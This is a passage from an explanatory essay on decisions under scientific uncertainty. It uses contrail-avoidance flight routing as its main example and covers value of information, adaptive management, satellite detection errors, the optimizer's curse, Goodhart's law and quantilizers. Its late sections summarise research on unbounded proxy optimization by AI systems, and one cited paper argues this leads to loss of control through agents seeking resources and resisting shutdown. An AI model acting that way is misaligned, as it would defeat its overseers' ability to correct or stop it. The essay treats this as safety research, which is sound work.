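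Klaus Gierens, who works at the same German institute as Voigt, disagreed. In a May 2026 preprint, *Exchange rates, trade-offs and risks in mitigation options for aviation*, he called the method "inadequate for its purpose" and its results partly arbitrary.

Prather and colleagues estimated the warming effect of a year of aviation over the next 100 years, with central values of 33 for contrails and 81 for CO2. The contrail value could plausibly be too high or too low by a factor of 1.55, so there is about a two-thirds chance that the true value lies between 21 and 51. For CO2 the factor is 1.16, which gives a range of 70 to 94.

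If airlines burn 1 percent more fuel and cut contrail warming by N percent, the climate benefits when N times the contrail value exceeds the CO2 value. With the central values, that happens when N is above 81 ÷ 33, or about 2.5. Prather and colleagues used log-normal distributions, in which the logarithm of each value follows a normal bell curve. The probability of a benefit is then

P = Φ(ln(33N ÷ 81) ÷ s)

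Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point, and s is the combined spread of the two values on the log scale.

The formula in Gierens's text multiplies the two spreads, which gives 1.55 × 1.16 = 1.80, or s = 0.587. That would be right only if an overestimate of one value always came with a matching underestimate of the other. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, so the squares of the logarithms should be added:

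s = √((ln 1.55)² + (ln 1.16)²) = 0.463

This corresponds to a combined spread of 1.59. Gierens uses this second method for nitrogen oxides in his appendix, so the formula in the text is probably a slip.

The table shows the probability of a benefit with each method. The fourth column uses ordinary bell curves, with the values Gierens lists for them. The last column multiplies the contrail value by 0.38, the surface response Bickel and colleagues found in their climate model, and leaves the spread at 1.59.

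| Cut in contrail warming for 1% more CO2 | Spread of 1.59 | Spread of 1.80 | Ordinary bell curves | Surface response of 0.38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33% | 36% | 38% | 1% |
| 3% | 67% | 63% | 72% | 5% |
| 5% | 94% | 89% | 91% | 29% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97% | 83% |
| 73% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 99.1% | Over 99.9% |

Gierens is right that the choice of distribution is partly arbitrary, but neither that choice nor the method of combining the spreads makes much difference here. The surface response matters far more, lowering the probability for a 3 percent cut from 67 to 5 percent. The surface response comes from a single climate model, so 5 percent isn't the correct answer either. A probability calculated from published spreads can look precise while leaving out the largest disagreement.

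His main objection is that nobody can say exactly where a real measure belongs on the curve, because nobody knows the contrail total exactly. Suppose a measure removes 10 units of contrail forcing and adds 1 unit of CO2 forcing. If aviation's totals are 100 units for contrails and 50 for CO2, the measure cuts contrail forcing by 10 percent and raises CO2 forcing by 2 percent, a ratio of 5 to 1. If the contrail total is really 50, the cut is 20 percent and the ratio is 10 to 1. Prather and Penner respond that this counts the same uncertainty twice, because an error in the total also affects the estimated change.

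This objection is much weaker for contrail avoidance than for measures described in units of forcing. Trials report contrail avoidance as a percentage of contrail length, which doesn't depend on how strongly contrails warm the climate. The percentage would still be misleading if the avoided contrails had a stronger or weaker warming effect than average.

Gierens also notes that extra fuel produces nitrogen oxides, which warm the climate by forming ozone and cool it by removing methane. He finds that including both effects barely changes the curve. However, in his appendix he combines their central values of 49 and −30.17 into 1.62, which is the ratio of their magnitudes. Their sum is about 19. Using the sum, the effect of the extra fuel rises from 81 to about 100, and the break-even cut in contrails rises from 2.5 to 3 percent.

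The dispute matters most for small cuts in contrails. DLR's *Analysis tool supports contrail mitigation as anti-warming strategy* reports that the *Nature* paper analyzed 85,000 optimized flight paths and found that contrail warming could fall by 73 percent for less than 1 percent more CO2. At that ratio, the probability of a benefit exceeds 99 percent in every column of the table. The trade would even pass the 50 percent requirement that follows from the lowest social cost ratio. But the simulated cut may be far larger than airlines can achieve. Across all flights assigned to treatment in the American Airlines trial, contrails fell by only 11.6 percent, mostly because dispatchers seldom used the new plans.

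Like Bickel and colleagues, Gierens warns against applying a global figure to a single flight. For choosing tonight's route, he prefers methods based on multiple weather forecasts, like the one Borella and colleagues tested.

### When each rule fits

Maximizing expected value works well for small, repeated decisions when errors are independent and the probabilities are based on a good record of past results. Forecasts of where contrails will form come close to meeting these conditions, because researchers can check them afterward against satellite images. Estimates of contrail efficacy (the warming per unit of radiative forcing, relative to CO2) don't meet them, because the same error applies to every flight and can't be detected from any flight's result.

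When harm would be irreversible, the designer should set a worst-case limit, such as a rule that no plan may risk the last population of a species. The designer can then use expected value to choose among the plans that stay within the limit. It is better to apply the limit only to permanent losses, since almost any action has some conceivable bad outcome. The designer should also publish the list of theories so that other researchers can challenge what it includes.

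When experts disagree about the probability, the designer should first calculate the break-even probability. In the flight example it is 0.2, so experts who say 0.3 and 0.8 can both support the detour. If their estimates fall on both sides of 0.2, a set of probabilities or the confidence approach makes the disagreement visible, and robust decision making may identify a route that both sides accept. When nobody can offer a probability, minimax regret is a useful check on excessive caution, provided the designer fixes the list of options beforehand. The designer may also be able to postpone the choice and pay for a measurement that would narrow the range.

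## Deciding whether to measure before acting

A measurement can improve a decision only if some possible result would change what the designer does. Decision analysts use the term *value of information* for the expected gain from learning something before choosing, and they can calculate it before collecting any data.

Let V(a, s) be the value of action a if scientific account s is true, and let p(s) be the probability of that account. The *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI) is

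EVPI = Σₛ p(s) × maxₐ V(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ p(s) × V(a, s)

The first term is the average result for someone who learns which account is true and then picks the best action. The second is the best average result for someone who must choose without knowing.

In the rerouting example, the detour prevents 2 units of warming with probability 0.6 and otherwise adds 0.5. Without further information, the planner reroutes, for an expected value of 1.0. With perfect information, it would reroute only when the contrail is strong, for an expected value of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.2 units per flight, all of it from skipping detours that would add warming.

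### Studies that can be wrong

For a real study, the calculation has to average over its possible results. If x is a result and p(s | x) is the probability of account s after seeing it, the *expected value of sample information* (EVSI) is

EVSI = Σₓ P(x) × maxₐ Σₛ p(s | x) × V(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ p(s) × V(a, s)

Suppose a study is right 80 percent of the time, whether the contrail is strong or weak. It will report a weak contrail in 44 percent of cases: 32 percent where the contrail is weak and 12 percent where it is actually strong. After that report, the probability of a strong contrail is 0.12 ÷ 0.44, or 27 percent. This is still above the break-even probability of 20 percent, so the planner reroutes. The planner also reroutes after a report of a strong contrail, so the study has no value for this decision.

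If the study is right 90 percent of the time, a report of a weak contrail lowers the probability of a strong one to 0.06 ÷ 0.42, or 14 percent, and the planner stays on course. On 36 percent of all flights, the contrail is in fact weak and staying on course saves 0.5 units. On 6 percent, it is strong and staying on course gives up 2 units. The study is therefore worth 0.36 × 0.5 − 0.06 × 2 = 0.06 units per flight. In this example, a study is useful only if it is right more than about 86 percent of the time.

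The 0.06 is an average over very different outcomes. The study changes nothing in 58 percent of cases and makes the result worse in 6 percent. A manager who dislikes risk may care about more than the average. *Beyond expected values* (Akinlotan, Warne and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem.

The value of a study also depends on what the decision-maker believes beforehand.

| Probability of a strong contrail | Perfect information | Study that is right 90% of the time | Study that is right 80% of the time |
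|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

Information is most valuable at the break-even probability of 0.2, where the planner has no reason to prefer either action. Two experts who disagree about contrails may therefore both reason correctly and still disagree about whether to fund research on them.

Canessa, Guillera-Arroita and colleagues (2015), in *When do we need more data?*, give an example in which an imperfect test is worth a lot. A manager has 100 threatened frogs and can move 50 of them to a new site, which has an even chance of harboring a deadly fungus. Moving them would leave 135 frogs after ten years if the site is clean and 55 if it is infected. The average is 95, fewer than the 100 expected if they stay, so without more information the manager should not move them. Perfect information would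 add 17.5 frogs on average. A single test that detects the fungus 73 percent of the time, and correctly clears a clean site 94 percent of the time, would add 10.4. The test helps this much because the two actions are nearly tied and a negative result would change the decision. If the manager already thought the chance of infection was below 6 percent or above about three quarters, the same test would add nothing.

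Two studies can be valuable together even if neither is worth anything alone. Suppose two research groups study the contrail, each with an 80 percent chance of being right, and their errors are independent. If both report a weak contrail, the probability of a strong one falls to about 9 percent and the planner stays on course. Together the studies are worth 0.08 units per flight, more than the single study that is right 90 percent of the time. This matters for contrail efficacy, because the estimate of 0.21 comes from one climate model. A second model would help most if it shared few of the first model's assumptions about clouds.

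### From one flight to a fleet

If the dispute is about the physics of all contrails, one study can inform every later flight, so its value grows with the number of flights while its cost stays the same.

Dean and colleagues give an example of a detour that burns an extra 200 kilograms of fuel, which releases about 0.63 tonnes of CO2. We count the warming from that CO2 as one unit. *The Cost of Contrail Management* estimates that about 5 percent of flights need diverting. The table applies these figures to an airline with 1 million flights a year and to a world fleet with 40 million, at the American Airlines trial's price of $50 per tonne.

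| | One airline (50,000 detours a year) | World fleet (2 million detours a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | 6,300 tonnes, or $316,000 a year | 253,000 tonnes, or $12.6 million a year |
| Study that is right 90% of the time | 1,900 tonnes, or $95,000 a year | 76,000 tonnes, or $3.8 million a year |

Operation Blue Skies, a £5 million program (Ghose Chowdhury, 2026, *Closing the Loop on Contrail Avoidance with Satellite Verification*), gives a rough idea of what a large study costs. That is about $6.5 million at $1.30 to the pound. A study that cost this much and was right 90 percent of the time would take almost 70 years to pay for itself at one airline, but less than two years across the world fleet. Airlines acting separately would therefore underfund this research, which is a good argument for governments or the whole industry to fund it.

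These totals assume that every detour is as finely balanced as the invented one, and many real detours are not. Dean and colleagues estimate that their detour, which burns an extra 200 kilograms of fuel, prevents 18 tonnes of CO2-equivalent. Using the lowest efficacy in the range from Bickel and colleagues would cut this to about 4 tonnes, still far more than the 0.63 tonnes from the fuel. No efficacy in that range would change the decision, so measuring it isn't worthwhile for this detour. A designer should count only the detours whose net benefit could change sign, which would make the fleet totals smaller.

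If the uncertainty is instead about tonight's humidity, the airline needs a new forecast for every flight. The total cost of forecasting then grows with the fleet too, and each forecast is worth buying only if it costs no more than 0.06 units.

### What conservation studies have found

*Using the value of information to improve conservation decision making* (Bolam, Grainger and colleagues, 2019) reviews studies that applied these methods to biodiversity. Of 1,225 references, 30 qualified, and 18 of those were about managing a single species. The reviewers found it unclear whether or how the papers had informed management. Their review therefore can't show how often anyone did the research that the calculations supported, and it is hard to say whether the method has improved conservation.

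The calculated value of settling a scientific question is often small. *Optimal design of observational studies* (2016) describes an analysis of North Sea herring in which settling a question about how the fish reproduce was worth up to 240 million Norwegian crowns to the fishing industry, a gain of only 1.6 percent over what it could expect without the answer. Whether to do the research depends on how its cost compares with the 240 million crowns, not on the percentage.

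In *Why shouldn't I collect more data?*, Holden, Akinlotan and colleagues (2024) investigated why the value of information is usually lower than ecologists expect. They generated random problems with two actions and two possible states of the world. In half of these problems, information was worth nothing because one action was at least as good in both states. They also proved that in any problem with two actions and two states, information can never be worth more than half the largest difference in value between the actions in any one state. In the rerouting example, that limit is 1 unit, but information can be worth at most 0.4 units.

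The figure of one half shouldn't be taken as an estimate for real decisions. If payoffs are random, the action that is better in one state has an even chance of being better in the other, so one half is the expected result. Managers tend to commission an analysis when they are unsure what to do, so their options may be more closely matched than random ones. Holden and colleagues also found that the value tended to rise with the number of actions and states, and a flight planner has many possible routes.

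Governments may still be spending too much on data. *Half of resources in threatened species conservation plans are allocated to research* counts monitoring as part of that half, and compares it with a koala analysis in which the best share was at most 1.7 percent of the recovery budget. A result from one koala population can't be applied to every species, and monitoring has other purposes, such as showing whether money was well spent. But the gap is large enough that a manager should be able to name the decision each survey might change. Mongabay's *Conservation collects more data than ever. What is it for?* (2026) points out that spending time and money on data can leave less for acting on it.

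### Waiting when an action cannot be undone

Most of these calculations treat the decision as a single choice, but a decision-maker can often wait and choose later. *Value of Information analysis for marine conservation decision making* (Luhede, Verma and Upmann, 2025) reviews the marine research and concludes that the field needs to take more account of decisions that unfold over time.

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that the prospect of learning more is a reason to delay an irreversible action. The extra value of keeping the choice open is called *quasi-option value*, and it exists even for someone indifferent to risk.

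Suppose a government could drain a wetland for farming. Draining is worth +10 if the wetland has only common species and −8 if it has a species found nowhere else, and these are equally likely. Draining now therefore has an expected value of +1. But a survey will settle the question in five years. If the government waits and the survey finds only common species, it can drain the wetland for a gain of 8, which is 2 less than before because of the lost harvests. If the survey finds the unique species, it can leave the wetland alone, for a value of 0. Waiting therefore has an expected value of +4.

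Without the survey, waiting would be worth 0, because draining later would have an expected value of −1 and the government would do better to leave the wetland alone. The quasi-option value is 4, the difference between the value of waiting with the survey and without it. Waiting is no longer the better choice if the lost harvests are worth more than 8.

Contrail avoidance is much easier to reverse. An airline can drop the policy the next day and lose only the fuel it has already burned, although the CO2 from its detours stays in the atmosphere. Contrails also keep forming while researchers study them. *The climate opportunities and risks of contrail avoidance* projects that without avoidance, contrails would contribute 0.054 °C of warming by 2050 and aviation's CO2 0.040 °C. In its simulation, postponing avoidance from 2035 to 2045 did more harm than starting on time with a method that was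 only 25 percent effective.

That comparison relies on the simulation's estimate of contrail warming, which is itself disputed. If contrails warm the surface much less than the model assumes, a delay does proportionally less harm. Ten years is also far longer than most proposed trials need, so the result is a weak argument against a study that takes a winter or two.

In the rerouting example, an airline that suspends its detours for a year gives up 1.0 unit per flight. If it then has perfect information, it gains 0.2 units per flight in each later year, so it needs five years to make up the loss. If the study is right 90 percent of the time, it needs almost 17 years. The airline would do better to keep rerouting while the study runs, because it would get the same information without the loss. Waiting makes sense when acting would destroy what the study is supposed to help protect, as with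 the wetland, or would make it impossible to learn the answer.

### Using actions as experiments

Ecologists developed *adaptive management* for cases where the best way to learn about a system is to manage it. C. S. Holling and colleagues set out the approach in a 1978 book, and Carl Walters, who worked on fisheries, developed its mathematics. Managers write down rival models, choose an action, record each model's predictions, and then give more weight to the models that predicted well. They repeat this every season. The US Fish and Wildlife Service has used the method since 1995 to set duck-hunting rules, comparing each year's mallard count with several models' predictions.

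The herring question shows how the choice of action affects what managers can learn. In one model, the number of young fish levels off as the number of parents grows, while in the other it peaks and then declines. If managers keep the parent stock at about the same size every year, both models can fit the data equally well forever. To tell them apart, managers would have to fish less for a few years and see whether the number of young fish falls. They would lose some catch in the short term but might gain a better catch limit for decades. Choosing actions partly to learn from them is called active adaptive management, as opposed to passive adaptive management, in which managers update the models from whatever data turn up.

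Canessa and colleagues describe a plan to release captive-bred pond turtles in northern Italy over three consecutive years. Managers can release the turtles at three, four or five years old. Keeping them longer protects them from predators but may make them cope worse after release. If the managers released a mix of ages in the first year and tracked their survival, they could use the results to choose release ages for the next two.

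An airline can learn from its detours by randomly keeping some flights that are predicted to form contrails on their original routes and comparing them with the flights it reroutes. If it keeps one eligible flight in ten on its original route, it gives up an average of 0.1 units per eligible flight. That is more than the imperfect study's value of 0.06 units per flight, so the airline should end the experiment, or shrink the comparison group, once further results are unlikely to change its routes.

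Adaptive management works poorly when the system changes faster than managers can learn about it. Xu and colleagues give climate change as an example of an outside change that forces managers to keep repeating the cycle of monitoring, planning and action. Adaptive management also needs an outcome that people can observe, so an airline can learn from flights where contrails form but not what their efficacy is.

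### Satellite checks and their errors

Satellites can keep measuring contrail formation over time, but contrails are hard to see from orbit. Geostationary satellites, which stay above the same part of the Earth, take an image every 5 to 15 minutes at a resolution of 0.5 to 2 kilometers. By the time a contrail is wide enough to show up in these images, the wind has usually moved it away from the flight path, and another aircraft may have passed nearby. *Contrail-to-Flight Attribution Using Ground Visible Cameras and Flight Surveillance Data* (2025) reports that there is no large set of satellite images in which people have matched contrails to flights. Researchers therefore can't directly measure how often their software matches a contrail to the wrong aircraft, and some have tested it on simulated contrails instead.

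Ground cameras can help because they record a contrail while it is young and close to its aircraft. *GVCCS* (2025), which presents a set of such images, describes a system that would use ground cameras to identify the flight and then satellites to follow the contrail. But cameras cover only a small patch of sky, and the middle of the Atlantic has no ground to put them on.

Detection software can miss contrails and report ones that aren't there. Ghose Chowdhury trained a small model on satellite images in which contrails covered 0.18 percent of the pixels. It found 62 percent of the contrail segments that people had labeled, but it also reported contrails in 42 percent of the images that had none. A conventional network raised false alarms in only 2 to 3 percent of the images without contrails, but it found 54 percent of the segments even with enlarged input images. Ghose Chowdhury's model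 can produce several answers for the same image, and these vary more when it has mistaken natural cirrus for a contrail, so people could review the images where the answers vary most.

A detector can score well on one metric and still be useless. One version of the model covered 96 percent of the length of the real contrails because it drew lines almost everywhere, and only 1 percent of the pixels it marked were correct.

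Missed contrails bias a trial's estimate of the percentage reduction only if the software misses a larger share of them in one group, for example because the contrails that remain after a detour are fainter. False alarms make the reduction look smaller even if they add the same amount to both groups. Suppose contrails cover 10 percent of the distance flown in the control group and 4 percent in the treatment group, a reduction of 60 percent. If the software finds 62 percent of the contrails in both groups, it reports 6.2 and 2.5 percent, which is still a reduction of 60 percent. If false alarms then add 2 percentage points to each group, it reports 8.2 and 4.5 percent, an apparent reduction of only 45 percent.

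For a single flight, missed contrails matter much more. Suppose a rerouted flight has an even chance of forming a contrail, and the software detects 62 percent of contrails with no false alarms. If it detects nothing, the chance that a contrail formed is still 28 percent. An airline that claimed credit for every clear image would therefore claim too much.

Ghose Chowdhury writes that without reliable detection, a program can't distinguish a successful diversion from a wrong forecast. Even with reliable detection, finding no contrail behind a rerouted aircraft could mean that the detour worked or that none would have formed on the original route. The airline needs comparison flights to tell the difference, so a permanent avoidance program should keep a small randomized control group.

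### Systems that ask before they act

An AI planner can use the same calculation to decide when to ask a question. It needs several scientific accounts, each with a probability, instead of a single constant. Before acting, it finds the best plan under each account. If the plans are all the same, it has no reason to ask. If they differ, it simulates the possible answers to each question it could ask, updates the probabilities for each answer, and plans again. It then asks the question with the largest expected improvement after subtracting any loss from asking.

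For example, the data center's 10-megawatt-hour job in the small invented grid causes 4 tonnes of CO2 at night. Suppose at noon it would cause none if the grid has surplus solar power, but 9 tonnes if the coal plant has to produce more. With even odds, moving the job to noon would add 0.5 tonnes on average, so the scheduler leaves it at night. If the scheduler could first find out whether there is a surplus, it would move the job only when there is one, saving 4 tonnes half the time, or 2 tonnes on average. Where the grid operator publishes that information promptly, the scheduler should check it before deciding whether to move each job.

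Planning researchers treat a question as one more action the system can take. Xu and colleagues discuss one framework for this, the partially observable Markov decision process, in which a planner chooses a sequence of actions without knowing the exact state of the world. For instance, a planner designing protected areas can buy land now or delay the purchase to gather more information. Solving such problems exactly is usually too slow, so practical systems take shortcuts, commonly by evaluating one question at a time. A system that does this would never choose either of the two 80 percent studies, because each has no value without the other.

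A planner that treats a disputed figure as certain will never seek information about it. If the efficacy is fixed at one value, the planner has only one account to consider, so information about the efficacy has zero value by definition. Overconfidence has a similar but weaker effect. If a system gives a strong contrail a probability of 0.99, even perfect information appears to be worth only 0.005 units per flight. Designers should therefore set the starting probabilities from the published disagreement and check that the system seeks information when given a problem near the break-even point.

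People should decide in advance which experiments the system may run. A conservation planner might learn a great deal by leaving a rare species unprotected, and the calculation would rule that out only if the loss of the species were weighted heavily enough. People also have to answer questions about values. Inverse reward design treats a written objective as evidence of what its designer wanted, and so extends uncertainty about the science to the goal.

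### Hypotheses missing from the list

These calculations cover only the accounts already on the list, which is their main limit. For example, adding an account in which the contrail cools the climate, with a probability of 5 percent, raises the value of perfect information from 0.2 to 0.34 units per flight. Before anyone thought of that account, nothing in the formula indicated that 0.2 was too low.

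Lean-burn aircraft engines can emit up to 100,000 times fewer soot particles than conventional ones, so researchers had reason to expect thinner and shorter-lived contrails. Dean and colleagues describe recent in-flight measurements that found about as many ice crystals as behind conventional engines, probably because water froze on other particles in the exhaust when soot was scarce. A calculation of whether to make those flights would have underestimated their value if it assumed that ice forms only on soot.

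Xu and colleagues list such "unknown unknowns" among the open problems for AI in conservation, and suggest management programs that build general knowledge while informing particular decisions. This could mean reserving part of a monitoring budget for observations with no calculated value. Ecologists who want more data than a value-of-information analysis recommends may partly be thinking of such surprises. But that argument could justify almost any survey unless someone caps the budget.

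Updating the probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because they always add up to 1 across the listed accounts. If the list contains only a strong and a weak warming effect and the observations show cooling, the system will assign almost all the probability to the weak effect, even though the data contradict it. The designer should also have the system check how well each account predicts the observations, and alert people when none predicts them well.

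## Limiting optimization and keeping the system uncertain about its objective

Measurement reduces the errors in an objective but rarely removes them all. A search for the highest score tends to find the errors that remain. Designers can limit the damage by restricting how hard the system optimizes, or by making it treat its objective as uncertain.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler showed that picking the option with the highest estimate leads to disappointment on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. They called this the *optimizer's curse*.

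Let μᵢ be the true value of option i and Vᵢ its estimate, which equals μᵢ plus an error that averages zero. Call the option with the highest estimate c (for chosen) and the option with the highest true value b (for best). Because V_c is always at least as high as V_b,

E[V_c] ≥ E[V_b] = μ_b ≥ E[μ_c]

The equality holds because b does not depend on the errors, so its estimate is right on average. The last step holds because no option is better than the best one. So on average, the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as its true value, and strictly higher whenever errors can change which option has the highest estimate.

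The gap between the chosen option's estimated and true values grows with the number of options. Suppose n options all have a true value of 0, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is below x with probability Φ(x)ⁿ, and its mean is 0.85 for 3 options, 1.9 for 20 and 3.2 for 1,000. A planner that chose the highest estimate among 1,000 equally good routes would therefore report an average gain of 3.2 when the true gain was 0.

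The gap shrinks when the options really do differ. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give these figures for three options with equally spaced true values:

| Spacing between true values | Average overestimate | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Their original paper gave an overestimate of only 0.22 for a spacing of 1, because of a mistake in the simulation. The curse therefore fades more slowly than they first reported.

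### Shrinking the estimates

The usual correction is to move each estimate toward the value one would have expected before making it. If the true values of similar options are normally distributed with mean m and variance τ², and an estimate V has an error variance of σ², the corrected estimate is

m + (V − m) × τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

Suppose the contrails in a planner's records cause warming equivalent to 10 tonnes of CO2 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The planner estimates 18 tonnes for a night flight, with an error of 2.5, and 22 tonnes for a day flight, with an error of 10. Correcting for error moves the less certain estimate further toward the average, giving 16.4 tonnes for the night flight and 12.4 for the day flight, so the night flight ranks higher. If both estimates had the same error, their order would not change, but the lower figures could still change how much fuel the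 planner was willing to burn to avoid contrails.

The correction depends on m and τ. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online explainer of the method, objected that it isn't obvious where such figures should come from. One answer is to estimate them from the options themselves. If the scores have a variance of 125 and their errors have a variance of 100, the true values have a variance of about 25. Statisticians call this approach hierarchical Bayesian analysis, and *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post, points out that Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one from the following year both use it. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, apply shrinkage to randomized product tests, where companies often launch changes whose estimated effects were too high.

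The planner can also get a second estimate for its top-ranked option. If the new errors are independent of the old ones, this estimate is unbiased, because it was not used to choose the option.

Shrinkage fails when all the estimates rely on the same mistaken theory. If contrails cause half as much warming as the theory implies, the true average is 5 tonnes. The planner still shrinks its estimates toward 10, because every score in its records is twice as high as it should be.

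If the options share a fraction ρ of their error variance, the average overestimate from selection falls to √(1 − ρ) times its value for independent errors. With 1,000 equally good options and ρ = 0.5, it is 2.3 instead of 3.2. But the shared error, which has a standard deviation of 0.7, persists the next time the planner chooses, and comparing the options can't reveal it because it affects them all equally. The planner can detect it only with outside evidence, such as a rival theory or a measurement of the effect itself.

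### Goodhart's law and incomplete objectives

The optimizer's curse is one mechanism behind *Goodhart's law*, which people usually state as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms in 2018:

- **Regressional:** selecting high scores also selects lucky errors, as in the optimizer's curse.
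- **Extremal:** the relationship between the measure and the goal changes at extreme values.
- **Causal:** the measure and the goal tend to rise together, but raising the measure doesn't raise the goal. A forest with many birds may also have many insects, but releasing caged birds there won't add insects.
- **Adversarial:** other people exploit the measure. A landowner might let a field deteriorate to qualify for restoration money.

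An objective can also fail because it leaves something out, as in the content-platform example from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. The platform's overall value is the sum of its revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of these four numbers can't add up to more than 100. The best possible result is 5 for each, a total of 20.

Suppose the platform starts with 3 each for revenue and engagement and 6.4 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 18.8. The optimizer is rewarded only for the sum of revenue and engagement. If it raises those two equally and lowers the other two equally, the total of all four rises to 20 and then falls to 14.1, with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and 0 each for diversity and well-being.

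Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns any fixed objective that omits at least one thing people care about. Under two conditions, optimizing it without limit eventually drives the true value below any level one chooses:

- Going far enough in any direction is either impossible or makes things worse. In mathematical terms, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and are at least as good as any given level must be *compact*. One case where this holds is when people care less and less about each extra unit of something, relative to the resources it takes.
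- At least one omitted quantity can fall far enough.

The second condition matters in practice. If diversity and well-being couldn't fall below 4, the platform would end with a total of 19.7, which is better than where it started. Minimum levels can therefore protect against an incomplete objective, but only for quantities someone has thought to protect.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that compactness is too weak a condition because it doesn't guarantee any harm when there is a floor like the one above. Neth also considers it too strong, because it rules out every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can fail in those cases too. Neth proposes a simpler condition, which is that some omitted quantity is now above its minimum and any possible state with that quantity at its minimum would be worse than the present one. If this holds, optimizing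 the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. Like the original theorem, this result doesn't predict how soon the decline begins.

A scientific theory can omit something as easily as a designer can. For instance, a contrail planner's objective is incomplete if it has no term for nitrogen oxides, although the damage is limited because the planner can take only a narrow range of actions.

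### Changing the proxy along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two ways to prevent the decline. The first is for the optimizer to keep every omitted quantity at its present level, so that any gain on a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. The second is for people to keep updating the proxy. They work out which quantities would currently bring the most benefit for the resources used, reward only those, run the system briefly, and then choose again. On the platform, they would reward revenue and engagement until both reached 5, and then stop.

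Updating the system's objective works only if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how quickly people respond. If the system might waste resources, only switching it off immediately guarantees no loss.

Neth objects that people who could measure all these quantities would hardly need a proxy. A less demanding approach is to stop optimizing when things get worse and look for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether things are improving, but even that can be difficult to tell, because effects may take time to appear and changes may have other causes. With contrails it is probably impossible, since nobody could detect the effect of one airline's detours on global temperature.

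### Proxies that are almost right

Testing a proxy before use may not be enough either. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied how closely a proxy must match people's values to be safe under unlimited optimization. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimizing it drives the true value to its lowest possible level.

Their simplest example is a railroad junction with two switches, which have four possible settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. A proxy that had the first three values right but gave the crash a value of 1 would be right about three quarters of the settings, yet the optimizer would cause the crash. If people consider no state perfect, a catastrophic proxy can pass any test that allows an error in even one state. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, so a catastrophic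 proxy could pass even a test that required 99.9999 percent accuracy.

When states vary continuously, catastrophic proxies provably exist at every level of accuracy short of perfection, because a proxy only needs a narrow spike at the worst state to be catastrophic.

In a third model, the proxy includes everything people care about but weights those things differently than people do. For example, a system that runs a restaurant might value both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. This can happen when some outcome is terrible for people even though no part of it can be improved without making another part worse. A conservation planner with poorly chosen weights for carbon and biodiversity could have the same problem.

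These proofs show that catastrophic proxies exist, but they don't show how likely training is to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and say the spike isn't particularly natural. The proofs also assume that the optimizer can eventually reach the states it scores highest. Scientific errors also tend not to create a spike at the worst outcome. A wrong figure for contrail efficacy, for example, changes every flight's score by the same proportion.

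Marklund and colleagues instead calculated how much information about the designer's preferences an objective must contain to be safe for a very capable agent to pursue. The objective can't just describe one safe outcome, because that outcome may be unattainable. They suggest that for a coding agent, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

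The paper's main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A relaxed version allows groups of outcomes with the same value, but the groups must still be independent of one another. The independence assumption seems far too pessimistic for contrails, since similar flights in similar weather should have similar effects.

They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". Even with very little information about the designer's preferences, optimizing some proxy by some limited amount does better than acting without any information. The proof requires only that some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others, but it doesn't give a way to find the right amount of optimization.

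*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) concludes that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization, because training never makes a system pursue exactly the intended goal. Its argument that this mismatch would lead to a loss of control depends on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals would all seek resources and resist being shut down.

### Choosing at random among good options

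In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed one way to limit optimization, called a *quantilizer*. It starts with a base distribution of actions that the designer considers reasonably safe, such as the routes that experienced dispatchers would file. It ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

If an action has probability γ(a) in the base distribution, the quantilizer chooses it with a probability of at most γ(a) ÷ q. For any kind of harm, therefore,

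expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ expected harm from the base distribution ÷ q

With q at 5 percent, the expected harm is at most 20 times that of choosing at random from the base distribution. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is or which actions cause it.

Suppose a planner has 1,000 equally likely routes, and both their true values and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 1. The table's middle column shows the average true value of the chosen route. The last column shows what happens when there is also one disastrous route that the theory mistakenly scores highest.

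| Method | Average true value | Chance of picking the disastrous route |
|---|---|---|
| Take the top route | 2.3 | 100% |
| Random choice from the top 5% | 1.5 | 2% |
| Random choice from the top 10% | 1.2 | 1% |
| Random choice from all routes | 0 | 0.1% |

The middle column shows that when the errors are harmless, choosing from the top 5 percent gives up over a third of the benefit. A designer who trusts the scores should take the top-scoring route, perhaps after shrinking the estimates.

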